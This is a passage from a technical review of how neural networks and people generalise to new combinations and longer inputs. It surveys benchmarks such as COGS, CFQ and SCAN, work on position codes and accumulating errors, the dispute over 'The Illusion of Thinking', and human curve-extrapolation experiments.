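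Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. All scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but averaged 16–35% on the held-out ones. Scores on the held-out sentences had a standard deviation of 6–8 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of examples.

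These averages combine two kinds of test case with very different results. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 of the 21 cases as lexical, meaning that they put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. The other three are structural. In one, the training sentences have modified objects, such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test sentences have modified subjects, such as "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training. Accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the lexical cases only require a learner to fill fixed templates.

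A network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or 86%, on COGS. An overall score below that is therefore no evidence of structural generalisation.

Researchers also dispute what failure on the structural cases shows. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how COGS writes its logical forms greatly affect scores. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) examined a COGS task on which no current model had made progress, and argued that the training data leave the intended rule ambiguous or even contradict it. The modifier case shows how ambiguity can arise, because its training sentences fit a grammar in which only objects take modifiers. Kim and Linzen defend the test by arguing that children probably don't hear modifiers in every position either, yet learn the general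 rule. But children hear far more varied language than COGS contains.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a measure of how much the combinations in a test differ from those in training. They applied it to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, most of them about films, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The network has to turn each question into a database query. A program builds the questions from rules, so Keysers and colleagues could record every rule used in each one. They call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds.

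Let $p_k$ be the share of compound $k$ among all compounds in the training set, and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The compound divergence is

$$\mathcal{D}_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}$$

Compound divergence is 0 when the two sets contain compounds in the same proportions and 1 when they have no compound in common. Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, the measure depends heavily on whether a compound occurs in training and only slightly on how often. Atom divergence uses the same formula for atoms, with both exponents set to 0.5. A good test has low atom divergence and high compound divergence, so the parts are about equally common in both sets but their combinations differ.

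A toy example has two question patterns, "Who … Inception?" and "Did Nolan … Inception?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". The four pairings of pattern and verb are the only compounds, and the example leaves out the weights that Keysers and colleagues use to avoid counting overlapping compounds twice. The table lists the pairings' shares in the order who/direct, who/produce, did/direct, did/produce.

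| Training shares (%) | Test shares (%) | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 0, 50, 50, 0 | 1 |
| 50, 0, 0, 50 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.46 |
| 40, 10, 10, 40 | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.07 |

Each verb appears in half of the examples in every set, as does each pattern, so the atom divergence is 0 throughout. In the second row, only two compounds occur in training, and the sum is $2 \times 0.5^{0.1} \times 0.25^{0.9} \approx 0.54$. In the third row, the compounds that are common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa, but the divergence is small because all four occur in training.

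Keysers and colleagues searched for splits of CFQ that maximised compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The three resulting splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three types of network, each trained on about 96,000 questions, scored 97–99% on a random split but averaged 15–19% on these three. The networks' most common error was to leave out part of the question, such as "executive produced" in "executive produced and edited".

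Accuracy also fell steadily across splits of intermediate difficulty. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11–22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls with divergence in networks designed for compositional generalisation.

Kim and Linzen object that a split chosen this way need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A low score on CFQ does not show which rule a network failed to learn, whereas COGS withholds named constructions completely. But CFQ tests many kinds of combination at once and lets researchers vary the difficulty continuously.

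### Puzzles and pictures

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) applied the same approach to visual puzzles. Its Procedurally Generated Matrices imitate a well-known IQ test in which people choose one of eight pictures to complete a three-by-three grid. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute (for example, a progression in the colour of shapes). Each split had 1.2 million training puzzles.

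Two of the splits concern colour (a shade of grey) and size, each of which has ten possible values. In the interpolation split, Barrett and colleagues trained networks on every second value and tested them on the others. In the extrapolation split, they trained on the lower half and tested on the upper half. Their best network, which compares the pictures in pairs, scored 79.0% in the interpolation split on new puzzles that used the training values, and 64.4% on puzzles that used the held-out values. In the extrapolation split, the corresponding scores were 69.3% and 17.2%. Guessing would give 12.5%.

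The interpolation split contains a little extrapolation by the range definition, because taking every second value out of ten leaves one end value outside the training range. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive the unfamiliar sizes and shades properly in the extrapolation split. If so, its score there is weak evidence of whether it had learned the relation.

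Other splits withheld combinations. The network scored 41.9% when a test puzzle paired two familiar rules that had never occurred together, and 19.0% when the rule itself was a new combination of a familiar relation, object and attribute. Training it to name the relations, objects and attributes as well as choose an answer raised the score on new pairs of rules to 56.3%, but did not help with extrapolation. Barrett and colleagues published no formal human baseline, since people come to such a test without training on it. In informal trials, people with a lot of practice could score above 80%, while newcomers often struggled.

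For ordinary pictures, researchers withhold combinations of "factors of variation", such as shape, colour and position. Many hoped that disentangled representations, in which a network encodes each factor separately, would make new combinations easy to handle. In an encouraging early result, *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed particular combinations from MNIST, such as thick 7s and narrow 0s, retrained a model on the remaining digits, and found that it could still reconstruct the missing kinds. But reconstruction is an easier test than producing a new combination from a description, because the model receives the picture it has to reconstruct.

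Later results were less favourable. According to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a series of studies by Montero and colleagues showed that more disentanglement does not necessarily improve compositional generalisation. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) reports a similarly negative finding in its title. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to factors that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. The term $ab$ in the earlier additive example is such an interaction, and a model can represent $a$ and $b$ separately without having learned it.

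### Training details, built-in structure and extra data

Some of the early failures were due to the training procedure. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, returned to the transformer that had scored 35% on the held-out part of COGS. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training once performance on ordinary validation examples stops improving. Turning it off raised the held-out score to 65%. Csordás and colleagues reached 81% after also changing the learning rate and the scale of the numbers that represent words and positions. Accuracy on the ordinary examples was close to 100% in all these versions, so measuring it would not have revealed the difference.

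Similar adjustments raised the average on the hardest CFQ splits only from 19% to 20%. The 81% on COGS is still below the 86% that a network could score without solving any structural case.

Csordás and colleagues had to examine performance on held-out combinations to discover that early stopping was harmful, and they recommend that future datasets include a separate validation set of such combinations. Keysers and colleagues advise against tuning on these examples because it leaks information about the test. Both positions have merit. Researchers can tune on held-out combinations to learn what a type of network can do under good settings, or tune only on ordinary examples to learn what it does when nobody knows which combinations will come up.

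Specialised designs improved some scores much more. Kim and Linzen cite a network by Gordon and colleagues that handled all of SCAN's withheld verbs. The network is permutation equivariant, so swapping two verbs in a command swaps the corresponding actions in the output. This builds in the missing assumption that "jump" behaves like "walk". Other methods reached 100% on parts of SCAN by adding symbolic components, but Csordás and colleagues note that such solutions brought limited gains on other datasets.

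Another approach is data augmentation, which creates extra training examples, often by recombining pieces of existing ones. Fu and Liu report that it improves scores on these benchmarks. It can also weaken the test if the recombining program produces the withheld combinations, because the network no longer has to extrapolate to them and the person who wrote the program has supplied the rule.

### Pretrained models and withheld words

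In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested two pretrained language models on SCAN's "jump" split. T5, which was pretrained on web text, scored 95.0%, but BART scored only 0.4%.

The experiment no longer works as intended for pretrained models. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that T5's training data almost certainly included sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. They compare the problem to testing a child's knowledge of the plural rule with the real word "slug", whose plural the child may remember, instead of an invented word like "wug". Their paper lists *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) among the studies whose interpretation this problem could affect.

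As a control, Kim and colleagues replaced the withheld words in COGS with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. T5's score fell from 83% to 64–69%. They attribute the drop to T5's exposure to the real words during pretraining.

They also tested the invented words in the same grammatical roles as in training, where T5 did not have to make a new combination, and the results complicate this explanation. Accuracy was 70–78%, compared with 74–80% on the new lexical combinations. T5 therefore handled the invented words no worse in new roles than in old ones, so much of the drop probably came from difficulty with the words themselves.

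A second control gives clearer evidence of a problem with combination. Kim and colleagues added new tokens to T5's vocabulary, each with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Overall accuracy fell to between 6% and 32%, depending on how they set the embeddings' initial values. Accuracy was 38–79% when the new tokens appeared in familiar roles, but only 7–37% when they appeared in new lexical combinations. Pretraining lowered accuracy in this test. A smaller version of T5 scored 75% without pretraining and 28% after the full amount.

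Kim and colleagues argue that a system which manipulated symbols by rule would perform about equally well whichever symbols it received. They acknowledge that the invented strings more closely match the nonsense words used in experiments with people, and that it is unclear what a new embedding would correspond to in a person. The second control is therefore a strong test of whether T5 applies a rule regardless of the symbol, but a weaker basis for comparing T5 with people.

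Word exposure is unlikely to be the only benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or even on computer code, improved results on SCAN and COGS, though both are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Jabbar and colleagues argue that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity in the hard COGS task without defeating the purpose of the test, because a model can use what it has learned about English to choose the intended rule but must still apply that rule to new sentences.

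### Results from 2025 and 2026

Fu and Liu trained two open-weight language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, on the older benchmarks. After ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answers, the models averaged 79–81% on the hardest CFQ splits, compared with about 20% for earlier networks trained from scratch. Some neural networks can therefore usually handle the withheld compounds, although pretraining makes it impossible to say how new the compounds were to these models.

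Fu and Liu then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for their complete answers and raised the CFQ averages to 81–84%. Mistakes by the models trained only by imitation often reproduced structures that were common in the training data. Reinforcement learning reduced such errors, but it mainly made the models more likely to give a correct answer on the first attempt. The two kinds of model did about equally well when each could make many attempts at a question.

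On COGS the same models scored 81–84%, still below 86%. An overall score can hide large differences between lexical and structural cases. In results cited in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), some earlier models reached nearly 90% on lexical cases and nearly 0% on structural ones. With a simpler output format they reached 10% on the structural cases, which suggests that the format was only part of the difficulty. SLOG, a successor to COGS, adds 17 structural cases, including relative clauses and questions, so a model can no longer get most of its score by putting familiar words into familiar templates.

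*COGITAO* (2025) tested larger models on coloured grids, where each task combines transformations such as moving and rotating an object. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both since superseded, did reasonably well when the grid size or the number of objects changed, but their performance dropped sharply on new combinations of transformations. Most models did significantly better when the prompt named the transformations than when it used arbitrary codes, so they probably drew on knowledge from pretraining. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, used synthetic pictures and found a similar decline in models that match pictures with captions.

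### Whether success on one split carries over

If these benchmarks measured one ability, they should rank models in much the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this with six types of model and 18 splits of four datasets. They calculated a rank correlation for each pair of splits, which is 1 when both splits put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.22, compared with 0.76 for repeated runs on the same split, so random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs had a correlation above 0.7.

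Splits of human-written datasets agreed with one another much better (0.54) than with splits of rule-generated ones (0.19). This is a serious limitation for small artificial languages such as SCAN, whose whole grammar has 38 rules. Their simplicity lets researchers specify exactly what is new, but it also makes the results a poor guide to performance on more natural language.

Splits made with the same method did not agree much either. Model rankings were more similar across splits from the same dataset than across splits that tested the same kind of composition. Even within SCAN, T5 scored 95.0% on the "jump" split but 34.3% on a split that withheld a command template and between 11% and 34% on three splits with high compound divergence.

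## Experiments with longer inputs and larger numbers than in training

When researchers withhold combinations, they can still disagree about which rule the training data supported. Length is easier to control. If the longest training example has 40 symbols, one with 41 is outside the training range by any definition of "outside". Researchers call success on inputs or outputs longer than any in training length generalisation.

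Length should hardly affect a learner that knows the rule. In column addition, the learner adds two digits and the carry, writes one digit and passes on the new carry, and this step is the same in the hundredth column as in the third. But length is an imperfect test, because a longer problem has more steps and so more chances for error. Someone who adds two 100-digit numbers by hand may well get a digit wrong without having forgotten how to add.

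Larger numbers can test a network in two ways. Some networks, such as the ReLU networks that extrapolated in straight lines, receive a number as a single input, so a larger number is a value outside the training range. A language model receives a number as a string of tokens, so a larger number is mostly a longer input.

### Early failures

Lake and Baroni also split their SCAN commands by length. They trained networks on the 16,990 commands whose translations had at most 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When they gave it the correct length of each answer, it reached about 60%, so some of its errors came from ending answers at the wrong point.

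In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They sorted the tasks by the kind of memory each requires. Parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, requires remembering only one bit. Reversing a string requires a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Recurrent networks generalised on parity, but transformers did little better than guessing on the longer strings. On tasks that require a stack or a more flexible memory, only networks with such a memory built in generalised reliably.

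Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave pretrained transformers further training on short problems and found that they did poorly on longer ones at every model size. Performance improved greatly when they instead put worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its steps. Written steps store intermediate results, so the model can apply one small rule many times instead of producing the answer all at once.

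In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied problems that require many steps, including multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The older GPT-3 was trained extensively on multiplication problems up to a certain size. It was nearly perfect on problems within that size but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen in training, without learning the general procedure.

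### How position codes break

A transformer's attention mechanism compares tokens to determine which ones to draw information from. The comparison ignores their order, so designers add a code for each token's position. In the simplest scheme, the code is a list of numbers learned separately for each position. If no training input has more than 40 tokens, the code for position 41 keeps its random starting values, like the weights from the last input digit in Marcus's identity task.

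Dubois and colleagues argue that recurrent networks, which have no explicit position codes, learn an internal counter that goes outside its training range on longer inputs. To avoid this, they expressed position as a fraction. If the $n$ words of a sentence are numbered from 0, word $s$ has position $s/(n-1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1.

No fixed fraction can locate the second word in every sentence, because that word is at 0.25 in a five-word sentence and at 0.125 in a nine-word one. Dubois and colleagues therefore also supplied the size of one step, $1/(n-1)$, and had the network compute a whole number of steps. They tested the design on chains of six "lookup tables", each of which turns one three-digit binary string into another. Networks trained on chains of up to four tables could extrapolate to longer ones.

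For addition, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) obtained a much larger gain in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They gave each digit a position code, counted from the start of its own number, and wrote numbers with the units first, so digits with the same place value shared a code. During training they started the count at a random value, so the models also learned codes far above 20. Transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits then added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

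The result is good evidence that the earlier networks did not fail simply because they hadn't learned carrying. But the designers built in a structured inductive bias by specifying which digits belong together. The random starts also turned part of the extrapolation into interpolation, since the position codes had already appeared in training, though never in such a long number.

### Which tasks should generalise

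In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict when a transformer will generalise to longer inputs. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can easily carry out. It allows very little arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer tends to do this if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, provided the training data are varied enough to rule out shortcuts.

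The conjecture predicts that a network trained to copy short strings will also copy longer ones if no letter repeats, but not if letters do repeat. Suppose the input is C A D B and the network has just written A. It can find A in the input and write the letter that follows, D. This method works at any length and needs no position codes. If the input is C A D A B, the letter after A could be D or B, so the network has to keep track of its place.

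Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the idea a mathematical basis in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They imagine a learner that picks the simplest transformer, by a certain measure, from all those that give correct answers up to half of some maximum length. They proved that, for a defined class of tasks, this learner is correct up to the full length once that length is large enough. The class includes copying without repeats but not parity or copying with repeats. Real transformers, trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150, largely behaved as predicted. However, the theorem assumes an idealised learner, and ordinary training may not find the simplest solution.

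### Failures that need no long calculation

Models can also fail on problems below their training range. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it made exactly the same moves as the program that generated its training data. When Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried an impossible one. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

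Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer. The training distribution includes these rare boards, but a million random draws would probably contain at most one. Accumulated errors cannot explain a failure on the first move, so Bhatia's small experiment is clearer evidence of a missing rule than most failures on very long problems.

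*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) gave language models such as GPT-4o a few input–output pairs from a hidden function and asked for its value elsewhere, without written reasoning. The prompt's wording acted as an inductive bias, so naming the right type of function improved the predictions and naming a wrong type made them worse. Even with no pairs, some models followed a default trend, such as a straight or steadily rising line. These trends could persist for inputs between 10 and 10,000, although the main experiments used the range from −5 to 5. A prompted model can therefore extrapolate a line correctly because a line was its default, much as Marcus's one-weight network passed the identity task.

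### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any slip spoils the answer. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps, that is about 37% if $p$ is 0.99 and about 90% if $p$ is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with probability $s$:

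$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The task length $H$ that gives an even chance of success is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. A learner that has the rule but occasionally makes mistakes in applying it will fail almost every problem that is long enough, so a collapse in performance on longer problems is not enough to show that the learner lacks the rule.

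Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. The prompt contained all the knowledge the models needed, and the task required no planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the largest open-weight model in the test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

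However, the error rate per step rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the earlier answers contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length itself did some harm. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the further accuracy fell, though models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect of earlier errors. GPT-5, the best of those tested in 2025, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, could execute 432.

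Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up together over a long input, and that the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate $r$, and the number $q$ of directions in which an error could plausibly go. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

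$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $c$ measures the length of the task. The table compares this curve with a constant error rate when both give 50% accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise, $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accumulating noise thus produces near-perfect accuracy followed by a sharp fall, even though the procedure stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with results from about 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks and three models from 2025. It fitted most of them well, including those for multiplication, which Dziri and colleagues had taken as evidence of a deeper limit. The fit is only indirect evidence of the mechanism, because many processes can produce a curve of this shape.

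The curve failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition, but it fit when the prompt prescribed a procedure for handling the digits. The researchers suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which a learner with one general rule would not need to do.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The question of what a collapse means became a public argument in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary while the rules stayed the same:

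- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor with another's agent unless their own is present.
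- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving the models a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

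Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the failures on the design of the tests. With a limit of 64,000 output tokens and about 10 tokens per move, a model can list the Tower of Hanoi solution for at most 12 or 13 disks. Some answers included a statement that the model was stopping to avoid excessive length. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they did so with very high accuracy.

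The objection about River Crossing is correct, but the others are weaker. Lawsen concedes that the output limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, and the suggestion that models chose to stop early does not explain their illegal moves. The programming test had few trials, and the required program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and that the first mistake in an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. To rule out bad luck in the random choice of tokens, they had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable one, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier than with random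 choice. The paper then appeared at the NeurIPS conference with its main conclusion unchanged.

The test with DeepSeek-R1 does not rule out accumulated error. In Raju and Netrapalli's account, the noise arises inside the network's calculations, so it remains even when tokens are not chosen at random. They gave models an explicit rule for each move of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, relabelled the disks at random to prevent recall, and varied how many moves the models had to write. Accuracy fell sharply, following the curve their formula predicts. Putting an algorithm in the prompt did not help, as one would expect if the models' weakness was in executing the steps. For Checker Jumping, the supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so following it was not routine.

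A constant error rate per move does not fit the Apple results either. If a model made a mistake every 40 moves on average, it would complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. It also sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. It could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. The contrast between the two puzzles is their best evidence that performance depended on familiarity, because if it depended on length, the model would have done better on River Crossing, which has shorter solutions.

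Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time so that output length would not be a problem, and the model still failed at about eight disks. This result counts against Lawsen's explanation. Accumulated error could still explain the failure, because the model can make a mistake on any move even when the task is split up.

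In River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The larger boat makes the puzzle much easier, as Shojaee and colleagues noted in their revision, so the success is weak evidence of planning. But it shows that a model could carry out a regular pattern of up to 200 moves without a mistake.

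### Newer models, with and without tools

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the Apple design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, both since superseded. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but fell steeply beyond a threshold, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

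Utsho and colleagues assume that a model with a real algorithm would decline gradually, so they read an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching. But their paper gives the formula $p^n$ for success at Tower of Hanoi, where $p$ is the probability of making each move correctly and $n$ is the number of moves. Under this formula, accuracy can fall abruptly even if $p$ stays constant, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles.

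Access to tools changed the results far more than the newer models did. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems that require many exact symbolic steps. The models answered 1% of the deepest problems correctly without tools, and 88% when they could write, run and revise programs.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compared the demand for tools to a student's complaint that a maths exam requires integration by hand when software can give the answers instantly. The comparison is fair if the aim is to measure how reliably a network executes steps by itself, but less apt for testing whether the model has learned the rule, because a program that works at every length is a complete statement of that rule. Writing such a program for an unfamiliar problem is better evidence of extrapolation than listing a thousand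 moves, provided the program was not in the training data.

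## People and networks given the same learning task

Benchmarks such as SCAN and COGS score a network's answers against a rule that the researchers chose. Giving people the same task shows whether they would choose that rule too, and how often they apply it correctly. If people apply the rule correctly only 80% of the time, a network that scores 80% does as well as they do.

### How people continue a curve

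Interpolation and extrapolation are easiest to tell apart when the input is a single number. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to predict how strongly a dose of an unknown substance would arouse people. Each dose appeared as a bar on a scale from 0 to 100, and the students answered by filling in another bar on a scale from 0 to 250. In 200 training trials, all with doses between 30 and 70, they saw the right answer after each prediction. They then made predictions for new doses from the whole scale, without feedback.

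One group learned a straight line, another an exponential curve that levels off, and another the parabola

$$y = 210 - \frac{(x-50)^2}{12}$$

On new doses inside the training range, the average error was only about 3 units. Outside that range, most students gave answers far beyond any they had learned and followed the general shape of the function, but with systematic errors. They guessed too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

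A habit of extrapolating in a straight line would explain the errors on the curves, because both curves lie below their tangent lines. At a dose of 70, the edge of the training range, the parabola is at about 177 and falling by 3.3 units per unit of dose. A straight line continuing at that slope would reach about 77 at a dose of 100, but the parabola steepens and reaches about 2. The students who extrapolated at both ends averaged 81 at the top of the scale and 63 at the bottom. ReLU networks make much the same error on $x^2$. However, this habit can't explain why students guessed too low when the function was a straight line.

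People also differ in ways the averages don't show. Of the 36 students who learned the parabola, 29 extrapolated at both ends and five only at the low end. The other two repeated answers from the edge of the training range, much like a network that only repeats its nearest training answer. The students' training scores would not have revealed these differences. According to *Function estimation*, such differences seem to be stable, and they predict whether someone relies on rules or on remembered examples when categorising things.

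DeLosh and colleagues compared several models of what the students were doing. A purely associative network did not extrapolate far enough, while a model that learned a polynomial rule reproduced the straight line and the parabola more accurately than the students did. A hybrid model, which stores training pairs and extends them in a straight line when given a new input, matched the students best. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* (2014) instead found that polynomial rules best fitted people's answers, but did not directly test the hybrid. People's preference for straight lines seems to be only a default. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* (2020) calls it "well-known", but in its own task people's judgements better fitted a process that settles towards a target level.

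### Curves built from simple parts

Many real curves combine several patterns. *Communicating Compositional Patterns* (2020) gives the example of atmospheric carbon dioxide levels, which follow a rising line plus a yearly cycle. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues asked whether people expect curves to combine patterns in this way.

The study used Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole curves. Their main component is a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two inputs should be related. A periodic kernel, for example, relates points that are a full cycle apart. Adding it to a linear kernel gives curves that rise and repeat, like the carbon dioxide record. The compositional model combines linear, periodic and smooth kernels by adding and multiplying them.

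In the first experiment, 52 people saw the beginnings of 20 curves and chose among three continuations of each. They chose the compositional model's continuation 69% of the time, a more flexible model's 17% and a purely smooth model's 14%. The researchers had built these curves from the compositional model's parts, so people might have been recognising the true pattern. In the next experiment, the curves came from the flexible model, but 65 new participants chose the compositional continuation 68% of the time. The second result is better evidence of an inductive bias, because people preferred compositional patterns even when these did not match the source of the data.

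Another 36 people drew the missing stretches by hand. Where the gap lay between data points, the compositional and smooth models predicted the drawings about equally well, with average distances of 58 and 56. Beyond the data, the compositional model did better, with an average distance of 84 compared with 98. The curves again came from the compositional model, which gave it some advantage. The researchers also chose the three basic parts themselves. *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) tries to avoid such choices by learning the preferences from data.

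### The invented-word task

People do not always find composition easy either. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (2022), participants learned how symbols corresponded to locations on a screen, then had to combine what they had learned to locate unseen symbols. In the second half of the experiment, 72% of people did better than chance, compared with 11% of standard neural networks.

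Much of this research responds to an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a system of symbols and rules explains why people have both abilities, whereas a neural network could have one without the other. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) said they had met this challenge, based on a task they gave to both people and networks.

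The task uses an invented language whose instructions translate into rows of coloured circles. The words and colours varied between participants, but one version looks like this:

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | red, green, blue, yellow | dax → red |
| fep | show the preceding colour three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | put the first colour on both sides of the second | wif blicket dax → green red green |
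| kiki | swap what comes before and after | dax kiki lug → blue red |

Participants saw 14 examples and had to work out what the words meant. "Zup" appeared only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. To interpret "zup fep kiki lug", a participant has to turn "zup fep" into three yellow circles, turn "lug" into a blue one, and swap the two parts to get blue, yellow, yellow, yellow.

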